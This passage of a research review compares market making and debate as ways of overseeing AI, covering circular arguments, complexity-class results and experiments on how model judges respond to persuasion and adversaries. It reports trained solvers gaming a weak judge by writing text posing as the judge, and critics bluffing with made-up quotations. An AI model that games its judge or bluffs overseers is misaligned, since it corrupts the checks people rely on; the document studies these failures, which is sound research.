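Shah objected that the judge now has to trust answers she can't check. During training, many of those answers will be wrong. If an adversary quotes a wrong one, she will respond as though it were right, and the predictor will learn from her mistaken verdict.

Another commenter asked what happens if the predictor is right only some of the time. The total of 1,024 donations depends on 2,046 smaller answers, from the single donations up to the two halves. Suppose the predictor has a one in a thousand chance of making a new mistake each time it learns one of these answers or the total. The chance that it makes no mistakes is 0.999²⁰⁴⁷, or about 13%. An adversary who knows the right total can't correct a wrong one, because the judge accepts only arguments built from the predictor's answers. Hubinger suggested sometimes training on the smaller questions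 as well, which would reduce the mistakes, but the judge would still depend on the predictor's answers.

### Answers that support each other in a circle

Even a predictor that no adversary can move may be wrong if its answers depend on each other. Shah's example was a predictor whose answers are 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8. Both are false, but an adversary can defend either one by citing the other, because each is a correct rearrangement of the other. Shah asked readers to imagine much longer equations, where the judge could check the rearrangement but not the equation itself.

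An adversary might break this circle by citing 3 + 5 = 8, if the predictor gets that right. But the judge would then have two arguments of the same form, one for 2 and one for 3. She needs something she can check for herself to choose between them.

To rely on answers she cannot check, the judge can accept only arguments that cite an easier question. For example, she could require an argument about a subtraction to cite one with both numbers smaller by one. Then 8 − 5 depends on 7 − 4, which depends on 6 − 3, and after five steps the chain reaches 3 − 0, which she knows. The chain must end because each argument leads to a question of smaller size, and size is a whole number that can't keep getting smaller forever. Hubinger's proof works for the same reason. The length of the list or the number of steps left in the program always falls, until the judge reaches a fact she can see.

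Hubinger thought that a judge could in principle make sure of this for anything a computer can work out. Shah answered that no judge would manage it in practice and compared the claim to saying that a person could in theory write down a reward function that captures everything she wants.

One commenter gave a reason for optimism about arithmetic. An adversary might argue that the last number on a list is 12, that the predictor gives 143 as the sum of the others, and that the total is therefore 155. A judge who knows that a half-trained predictor does better on simpler cases should find this more convincing than an argument that cites a longer list. Correct answers would then "creep up" from the easy cases. The commenter added that this is much less natural where it is not obvious what counts as a simpler case.

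Most questions people would want to ask are like that. If the curator judges maps by their watermarks, and watermarks by the maps she has already accepted, neither question is smaller than the other. The answers could then all agree and still be wrong, as in section 3.

Splitting a question can also change its meaning. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, described debates about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside it. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with its air, or only the ice. The displacement increases only if the term means the ice alone, but the water spills over only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases. In market making, the predictor might answer a smaller question correctly in one sense of an ambiguous term, and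 an adversary might then quote that answer in the other sense.

Shah allowed that circles might not matter much in practice, because there are usually many ways to argue for something true, and they are unlikely to all fail in a way that leads to the same wrong answer. Both he and Hubinger wanted experiments to find out.

### How debate deals with circles

Debate has an advantage here because it shows the judge a whole path of the argument. If Bob defends 8 − 5 = 2 by citing 2 + 5 = 8, and then defends 2 + 5 = 8 by citing 8 − 5 = 2, Alice can point out that his argument is circular. In market making, the judge sees no such path because she gets the predictor's answer without the reasons behind it.

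A circular argument may be too long to fit into the debate. Shah, who said he was pretty unsure about this, hoped that such a debate would end in a draw rather than a win for the circular side. He also hoped that short debates would settle most questions that matter, and that a debater would beat this strategy by saying early on that there was too little time to decide the question.

A commenter who had helped design OpenAI's debate rules proposed a stronger remedy. A claim would count only if both debaters agreed on it, and a debater who wanted to defend a disputed claim would have to give up points to go one level deeper. Suppose a debater earns 20 points for winning and loses 1 for each level. If Bob disputes Alice's total for the donations, she gives up at most 10 points to reach a donation the judge can look up, and comes out at least 10 ahead. If Bob defends a circular argument, he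 keeps losing points and never reaches anything the judge can check. Alice doesn't have to trace the circle; she only has to state a different answer. If Bob chooses not to go deeper, the judge has two unsupported answers and trusts neither. The penalty must be small enough that the longest honest argument is still worth making.

### Demski's objection

Debate still requires the judge to accept things she can't check. When Alice agrees that the first 512 donations come to £5,200, the judge takes this as true, although she could never add them up. Under the rules in *Writeup*, she assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so anything both of them accept must be true. Barnes and colleagues knew that this assumption would sometimes be false, but argued that it does no harm to the best possible play. If honesty usually beats every dishonest strategy, they reasoned, the best debaters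 will be honest, so how the judge rules between two liars doesn't matter. They had not worked out how the assumption would affect training.

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski called this strange behaviour for a judge. He wanted her to assess each claim on its merits, without pretending that the debaters are honest while they mostly aren't. She could then confirm only answers that come with a proof she can check, which gives NP instead of PSPACE. His judge also makes mistakes. In his example, she approves any travelling salesman's route that the system describes as "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking the distances. The next debater explains her mistake, and she adds up the distances. In this version, the later rounds of debate correct her but add no computing power.

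Shah replied by distinguishing two versions of *factored cognition*, the idea that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into parts they can handle. The strong version is that the judge can find the right split herself, and the weak version is only that a split she could check exists. Debate needs only the weak version and debaters who can find the split. Shah gave a short proof that honesty then wins. The honest debater presents the correct split, the opponent must dispute one of its parts, and they repeat this until they reach a part the judge can check.

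Demski's counterexample is a debater who refuses to dispute any specific step of his opponent's argument. Alice argues that 2 + 2 is 4. Bob says that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If anyone challenges the claim that 2 + 3 is 6, he says that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on. He never repeats himself, so his argument isn't circular, but it also never reaches a claim that anyone can settle. When Alice asks which of her steps is wrong, he says that there must be a mistake somewhere but that he doesn't have time to look for it.

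Some debate rules partly address this. Shah preferred rules under which each side must attack the other's argument. If it was unclear whose argument to examine, the judge could examine both, which would take twice the work. The penalty for going deeper also works against Bob, since an endless argument loses to one that ends. *Writeup* and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* both cut off an argument like Bob's by limiting its depth. The second also lets the agreed rule for combining sub-claims reject a split that is correct but too hard for a person to confirm.

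But a limit helps the honest side only if some argument for the true answer ends within it. Otherwise, neither debater can show the judge anything decisive, and honesty has no advantage. Some true answers have no supporting argument of any length. Demski asked readers to suppose that Plato had fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and that no evidence of it survives. Shah accepted that debate would not produce "fish". At best, it could lead to the answer that nobody can know, or to a guess based on the usual Greek diet.

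Demski suggested extending the judge's abilities in stages. Developers would train debaters with an unaided judge until they were confident that the debaters had stopped making claims a single reply could refute. They would then freeze that system and give it to the judge as a helper, so that she could check larger claims in the next stage. A judge who could check the sum of two donations would learn to rely on sums of four, then eight, and after ten stages she would have the total. This is much like Hubinger's induction, except that people could test each stage before building on it. A commenter thought the proposal was equivalent to letting the judge assume that the smaller claims were correct.

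### What each result assumes about the judge

All of these class results assume that the models play as well as possible. They differ in what they require of the judge.

| Method | Class | Assumption about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Market making, no quoted answers | NP | She follows the whole argument herself without a mistake |
| Market making, quoting the predictor | EXP | She ignores every argument that doesn't lead to easier questions, and believes the answers it quotes |
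| The same, with pointers | R | She can also find the relevant part of a text too long to read |
| Two-sided debate | PSPACE | She rules correctly on the last small dispute, and accepts whatever the debaters left undisputed |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | She also accepts contradictory answers from saved copies of a debater as proof of dishonesty |
| Debate with Demski's judge | NP | She may be fooled at first, but accepts a sound explanation of her mistake |

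The proofs of the two larger complexity classes for market making assume a judge who trusts the predictor and ignores every other kind of argument. They don't cover a judge who is even slightly swayed by anything outside the permitted forms, such as the misleading sample of two large numbers in section 3. In debate, the judge accepts a claim because an opponent who wanted to attack it did not. That is reasonable if the opponent could have found any flaw, but an obfuscated argument may have a flaw that no opponent can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited power, and listed debaters with realistic limits as an open problem.

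One commenter doubted whether these safety proofs apply to real systems, because if nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, nobody can build the optimal models the proofs describe. Shah agreed that real models won't be optimal but still thought the proofs useful, because he has more confidence in a learning algorithm when someone has proved that it would reach the best behaviour under ideal conditions.

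The ideal conditions include a judge who answers the smallest questions accurately. Irving has described debate as a fast way to get the result of a very large computation without people having to follow every branch. A developer has to ask whether the full computation would give a safe answer and whether training for debate would reproduce it. Irving pointed out that systematic human bias can make the answer unsafe even if training reproduces it faithfully. If the judge misreads every handwritten 1 as a 7, the debaters will learn to defend the total she would have reached by adding all 1,024 donations with that mistake, and a predictor trained by market making will learn the same wrong total. Irving's example was AI safety research, which many organisations plan to automate under this kind of oversight, and where people like to be optimistic that a new scheme might work.

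## What experiments show

The proofs about complexity classes assume models that play as well as possible. Experiments have to use existing models, and nearly all use another language model as the judge. No experiment seems to have trained Hubinger's predictor and adversary together. Holmes's 2024 notebook had open models play both roles but did not measure whether the answers improved.

### Market making without the training

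*From Competition to Coordination* comes closest to a direct test. One language model plays both predictor and adversary. The predictor gives an answer, its reasons and a probability. The adversary, told not to make up information, reads these and writes one sentence meant to move the probability as far as possible. The predictor then answers again with the earlier arguments in view. A run stops after ten answers, or sooner if the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of one another. The researchers tested 16 models on five sets of yes-or-no questions. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the first answer to the last, in percentage points.

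| Questions about | GPT (5 models) | Qwen (7 models) | Llama (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Dilemmas from advice forums | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| Common sense | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Everyday morality | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. GPT and Llama models accounted for 20 of those falls but only 45 of the combinations. The largest fall was 3.5 points. Most of the Llama gain on misconceptions comes from the biggest Llama model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three improved by an average of 1 point. The paper gives no margins of error, so changes of a point or two may be chance.

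For the Qwen models, the answer was true more often after the arguments than before them. But the paper does not report how often the runs settled, or whether the runs that settled were right more often than those that reached the limit of ten.

The test for settling is also loose. The opinion of the judge in Section 5 swings forever because she gives the latest argument a fixed weight. If that weight is one third, her opinion ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.6, and she would pass this test while changing her answer from no to yes and back every round. A price that climbs by 0.1 at each answer would pass at the third answer, while still climbing.

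The experiment also has no separate judge. The price is the predictor's own current opinion and neither role is rewarded, so the experiment cannot show whether a predictor learns which arguments will later fail. The adversary is told not to make things up, which makes it more like Katja Grace's liar than like Hubinger's adversary. The researchers acknowledge that they did not explore how the method performs with deceptive traders.

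The gain might come from giving a model a second chance to think, because the researchers did not test models that reconsidered without seeing any arguments. Several of them later ran a similar test on a different model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, review and revise its own answers for three rounds. Its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2% on misconceptions and by 12.4 points on graduate-level science questions, so reconsidering does not reliably help. This does not settle whether reconsidering produced the Qwen gains, though, because the Llama model of that size gained almost nothing from market making either. Running the same control on the Qwen models would take little compute.

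*From Competition to Coordination* also reports that market making was up to 8 points more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger gain over its own starting point. The comparison is weak evidence because the paper gives no table for it and does not describe the debate rules.

### A market with adversaries in it

Begin and colleagues also built a more literal market, in which ten copies of the Llama model trade on questions that have one true and one false option. Each copy starts with $100 and trades for three rounds on each of 50 questions, carrying its money over from one question to the next. It buys an option only if its stated confidence is higher than the price, and shares in the true option pay out. All the copies have instructions to find the truth, but honest ones are told to bet on it and adversaries to bet against it.

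Begin and colleagues compared the market with a form of debate in which the agents read one another's answers and then answer again, with no separate judge.

| Honest agents | Adversaries | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

A single agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time, and the market never beat that, even with only one adversary present. But the market's accuracy fell more slowly than debate's as adversaries were added. When nine of the ten agents argued for falsehoods, debate was right less than half the time, while the market stayed near 60%. The payouts are probably part of the reason, because an adversary that bets on false answers loses its money and can do less damage on later questions. Hubinger's procedure has no such payout.

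In a further test, a program stopped adversaries from betting whenever the price of the true option was above 0.65. Accuracy then rose from 58% to 75% with nine adversaries, and from 55% to 77% with eight. Begin and colleagues' explanation is that the market's pricing formula makes it expensive to overturn a confident consensus. But the expense is hardly prohibitive. Pushing an option's price from p to p′ costs 100 × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)) dollars. If the true option stands at 0.90, an adversary that has its initial $100 and a confidence of 0.95 in the false option will spend $85, which brings the true option down to about 0.38 in one trade.

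Another explanation fits the design better, although nobody has tested it. The program has the correct answer, but an adversary has to rely on its own judgment. Under the rule, adversaries trade when the price of the true option is low, which will often be when the models share a misconception. An adversary with the same misconception then bets against the option it mistakes for the truth, which pushes the price towards the right answer. If so, the result does not show that adversaries hold back when the price strongly favours the right answer.

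The honest agents' mistakes matter more for Hubinger's proposal. On most questions the ten copies were nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. For N agents with correlation ρ, Begin and colleagues estimate the number of independent forecasters as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). This formula gives 1.4 for ten agents, and adding agents can't raise it above 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were all between 66% and 70% accurate.

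Hubinger's adversaries are also copies of one model. If they all share a misconception, none will think of the argument that corrects it, and the verdict may settle on a falsehood. Begin and colleagues did not measure whether their prices settled, but their results bear on where a settled price would be and how often it would be true. Using different models as adversaries would help. Across four model families the correlation fell to 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues also found that a standard stage of training, in which a model learns to produce the answers that raters prefer, raised the correlation. In one open model it rose from 0.56 to 0.80.

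### Whether criticism makes a weaker judge more accurate

Early debate experiments mostly asked questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), found that debate helped judges when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), found that debate between language models helped judges, but less when the judge could also read the passage. Kenton and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), reported smaller and more mixed gains on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters could.

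*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returned to this harder setting. A strong model writes a program or solves a visual logic puzzle and argues for its solution. A critic, which is another copy of the strong model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, the judge, reads everything and decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition has no critic. The researchers scored judges by averaging how well they identified right solutions and how well they identified wrong ones.

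Criticism helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a judge. On the logic puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash improved by 14.0 points when judging Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 15.7 when judging Opus 4.6. A Qwen judge improved by 14.0 points on programs, but by only 7.3 when Elasky and colleagues gave it simpler instructions. In the other two pairings, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have accepted.

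Elasky and colleagues found that pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the failed pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. With only five pairings, this pattern is plausible but not established.

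Verdicts settled after a single criticism, and further rounds made almost no difference. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. In the pairings where debate helped, the verdicts settled very close to the critic's own opinion, with the judge's score ending within 3 points of the critic's. A mistake that the critic misses will therefore usually remain in the final verdict.

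### What happens when the debaters train

The models behind all of these results had not been trained to win. An adversary in training will look for anything that persuades the judge, including tricks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes that accepted its solution. In the debate version, a critic argued that the solution was wrong and received the remaining share. One model learned both roles. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

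In the baseline, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It wrote comments as though it were the judge in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver kept its best accuracy of 74.7%. The baseline peaked at 72.6%, and a model trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3%.

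A two-point gain is small. The more useful result is that accuracy did not collapse, because developers who lack an answer key would not know when to stop training. But the success depended on a limit of at most 150 words on what the critic could write. Without it, the critic's arguments grew longer and longer, the judge mistook length for quality, and the critic won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that a debater will learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict it. (People are open to such tactics as well. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 human judges shifted 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used devices such as jargon and padding.)

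A third turn, in which the solver replies to the critic, didn't help with the normal judge, but it did help after the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. With only two turns, the critic bluffed the weakened judge with made-up quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the problem. With the third turn, accuracy under the weakened judge was nearly as high as under the normal judge with two. This partly supports the optimistic view of refutation, although the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

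Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training settles. They matched each version of the solver against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and the reverse. Both stopped improving after roughly 40% of training, with no clear sign that they were endlessly adapting to each other, as Shah feared could happen in market making. This result is reassuring only for debate, because debate has zero-sum rewards and market making does not.

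Another experiment used a fixed set of solutions and rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic learned this slowly, although it learned to judge solutions accurately when its only task was to say whether they were right. So the critic could identify the right answer and still have trouble convincing the judge. This is direct evidence against assuming that a correction will succeed once somebody finds it, at least with a judge of this quality.

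### How model judges respond to repeated challenge

Every adversary in Hubinger's procedure argues against the current verdict, so the outcome depends heavily on how the judge reacts to being told it is wrong. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) measured this reaction in two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and its smaller version. Each model picked the better answer in 100 pairs of chatbot answers. When asked the same question again, the models changed 2 of their 200 verdicts. They changed none when neutrally asked to reconsider, 49% when given an argument for the answer they had rejected, and 74% when told that outside experts disagreed.

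Dutta and Moharir treated human raters' choices as right, since raters had already compared most of the pairs. The judges were initially right 68% of the time. After a challenge, they abandoned 45% of their right verdicts and 54% of their wrong ones. Wrong verdicts were slightly easier to overturn, which fits the optimistic view. But many more of the initial verdicts were right, so 64% of the reversals were from right to wrong.

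If further challenges kept working at these rates, a right verdict would become wrong with probability 0.45 and a wrong one would become right with probability 0.54. The share of right verdicts would then approach 0.54/(0.45 + 0.54), or about 55%, wherever it started. A long run of such challenges would help a judge who began at 50% and harm one who began at 68%. Real challenges would not keep working at fixed rates, but the calculation shows that a judge can stay highly accurate only if true arguments persuade much more easily than false ones. To stay at 90%, a judge would have to be nine times as likely to give up a wrong verdict as a right one.

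Dutta and Moharir also tried a fairer test, in which the challenge favoured one of the two answers regardless of the judge's verdict. Only 19% of verdicts changed, and the challenges steered the judge towards the favoured answer no more than a neutral request did. When the judge faced three challenges in sequence, 10% of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39% after an appeal to experts, and 19% after an argument from evidence. The drop from 39% to 19% shows that a later argument can undo the effect of an earlier one, and that the verdict depends on where the sequence stops.

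*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, used newer models and more rounds. Nine judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided questions such as whether a request was harmful or whether a machine had written a text, and then faced ten turns of challenge. When the challenger repeated a mild doubt, a counterargument or an appeal to authority, the judges kept about 80% of their verdicts, and almost nothing changed after the second turn. When another language model read the conversation and wrote a new argument each turn, the judges also kept about 80% after the first turn, but only about half after the tenth, and the share was still falling.

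Whether these verdicts settle depends on who is arguing with the judge. If the experiment had only repeated the scripted challenges, the judges would have appeared to settle after two turns.

Where the Meta team knew the right answer, 56–63% of the reversals under scripted challenges moved away from it, as did about 70% under the adaptive persuader. These figures need the same care as Dutta and Moharir's. If a judge starts out right 70% of the time, and challenges overturn right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, then 70% of the reversals will be harmful. The share alone therefore doesn't show that the judges prefer falsehoods, but it does show that the challenges made their verdicts less accurate overall.

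The Meta researchers chose hard, borderline cases. In a check on ordinary cases from one data set, the scripted challenges reversed verdicts 5 to 13 points less often, but the adaptive persuader did just as well. A more serious difference from market making is that nobody argued back, whereas Hubinger's next adversary would. Both studies therefore measure how easily pressure from one side moves a judge, without testing whether the other side could have moved it back.

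Both studies found that initial disagreement between judges was a simple warning that a verdict might change. In *Jagged Judges*, the verdicts most likely to survive were those on which the nine models had agreed before anyone challenged them. Dutta and Moharir found that 43% of verdicts changed when their two judges had initially agreed, and 75% when they had not. The judges' stated confidence did not help predict changes, because it was at least 70 out of 100 for every verdict, including those they soon gave up.

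### The order of arguments and Bayes' rule

The order of the arguments often changes a model's final verdict, though it would not change that of a judge who follows Bayes' rule. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), model judges decided legal disputes after reading arguments from both parties. Swapping the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. The winner usually varied much less when the same model decided without arguments. *When Order Matters* (2026) found that in a debate between one strong model and two weak ones, the group's final answers were more accurate when the strong model spoke first than when it spoke last.

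Section 3 relied on the martingale property, which means that nobody can predict the direction of an ideal judge's next change of mind. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses this property to define a language model's final belief, and *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a test. He, Shirado and colleagues recorded a model's opinion before and after each step of reasoning, then fitted a straight line that uses the earlier opinion to predict the change. The slope of the line is the score, which should be zero for an ideal judge. A positive score means that a model leaning towards yes tends to lean further towards yes, whatever the evidence.

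Researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. When the models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. The effect compounds at each step. With a score of 0.1, a model that has no tendency to move at 0.50 but starts at 0.60 will drift to about 0.76 after ten steps without learning anything new.

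When two copies of a model debated instead, none of the 18 scores on forecasts differed from zero by more than chance would explain, but 11 of the 18 on academic papers did, all of them positive. The debate scores are noisier than the others, so the forecast result is weak evidence that debate fixes the problem. He and colleagues also found that models with scores further from zero made worse forecasts, though they could not confirm this for the academic papers, where acceptance decisions are a poor measure of truth. Their test is therefore evidence about where verdicts end up and, for forecasts, also about whether they are true.

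Other tests find errors in both directions. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models follow Bayes' rule more closely, but that every model tested changed its opinion too little. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models received advice that either supported or opposed an answer. They responded to supporting advice about as much as Bayes' rule requires, and to opposing advice 2.58 times as much. The results are compatible, because a model may underreact to evidence in general and still overreact to criticism. For market making, the reaction to criticism matters more, since nearly every argument opposes the current verdict. An argument that ought to lower the judge's probability by ten points would lower it by about 26, and the reply would then raise it by too much, which gives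 an advantage to whoever speaks last.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes an error that an adversary could exploit more directly. Its models handled evidence in a mock trial roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. If the weak evidence also pointed to guilt, it should have raised the probability a little. A model that behaves like this is averaging the evidence instead of adding it up. An adversary could then win an acquittal by adding a weak argument for conviction, and no refutation would help, because the argument would be true.
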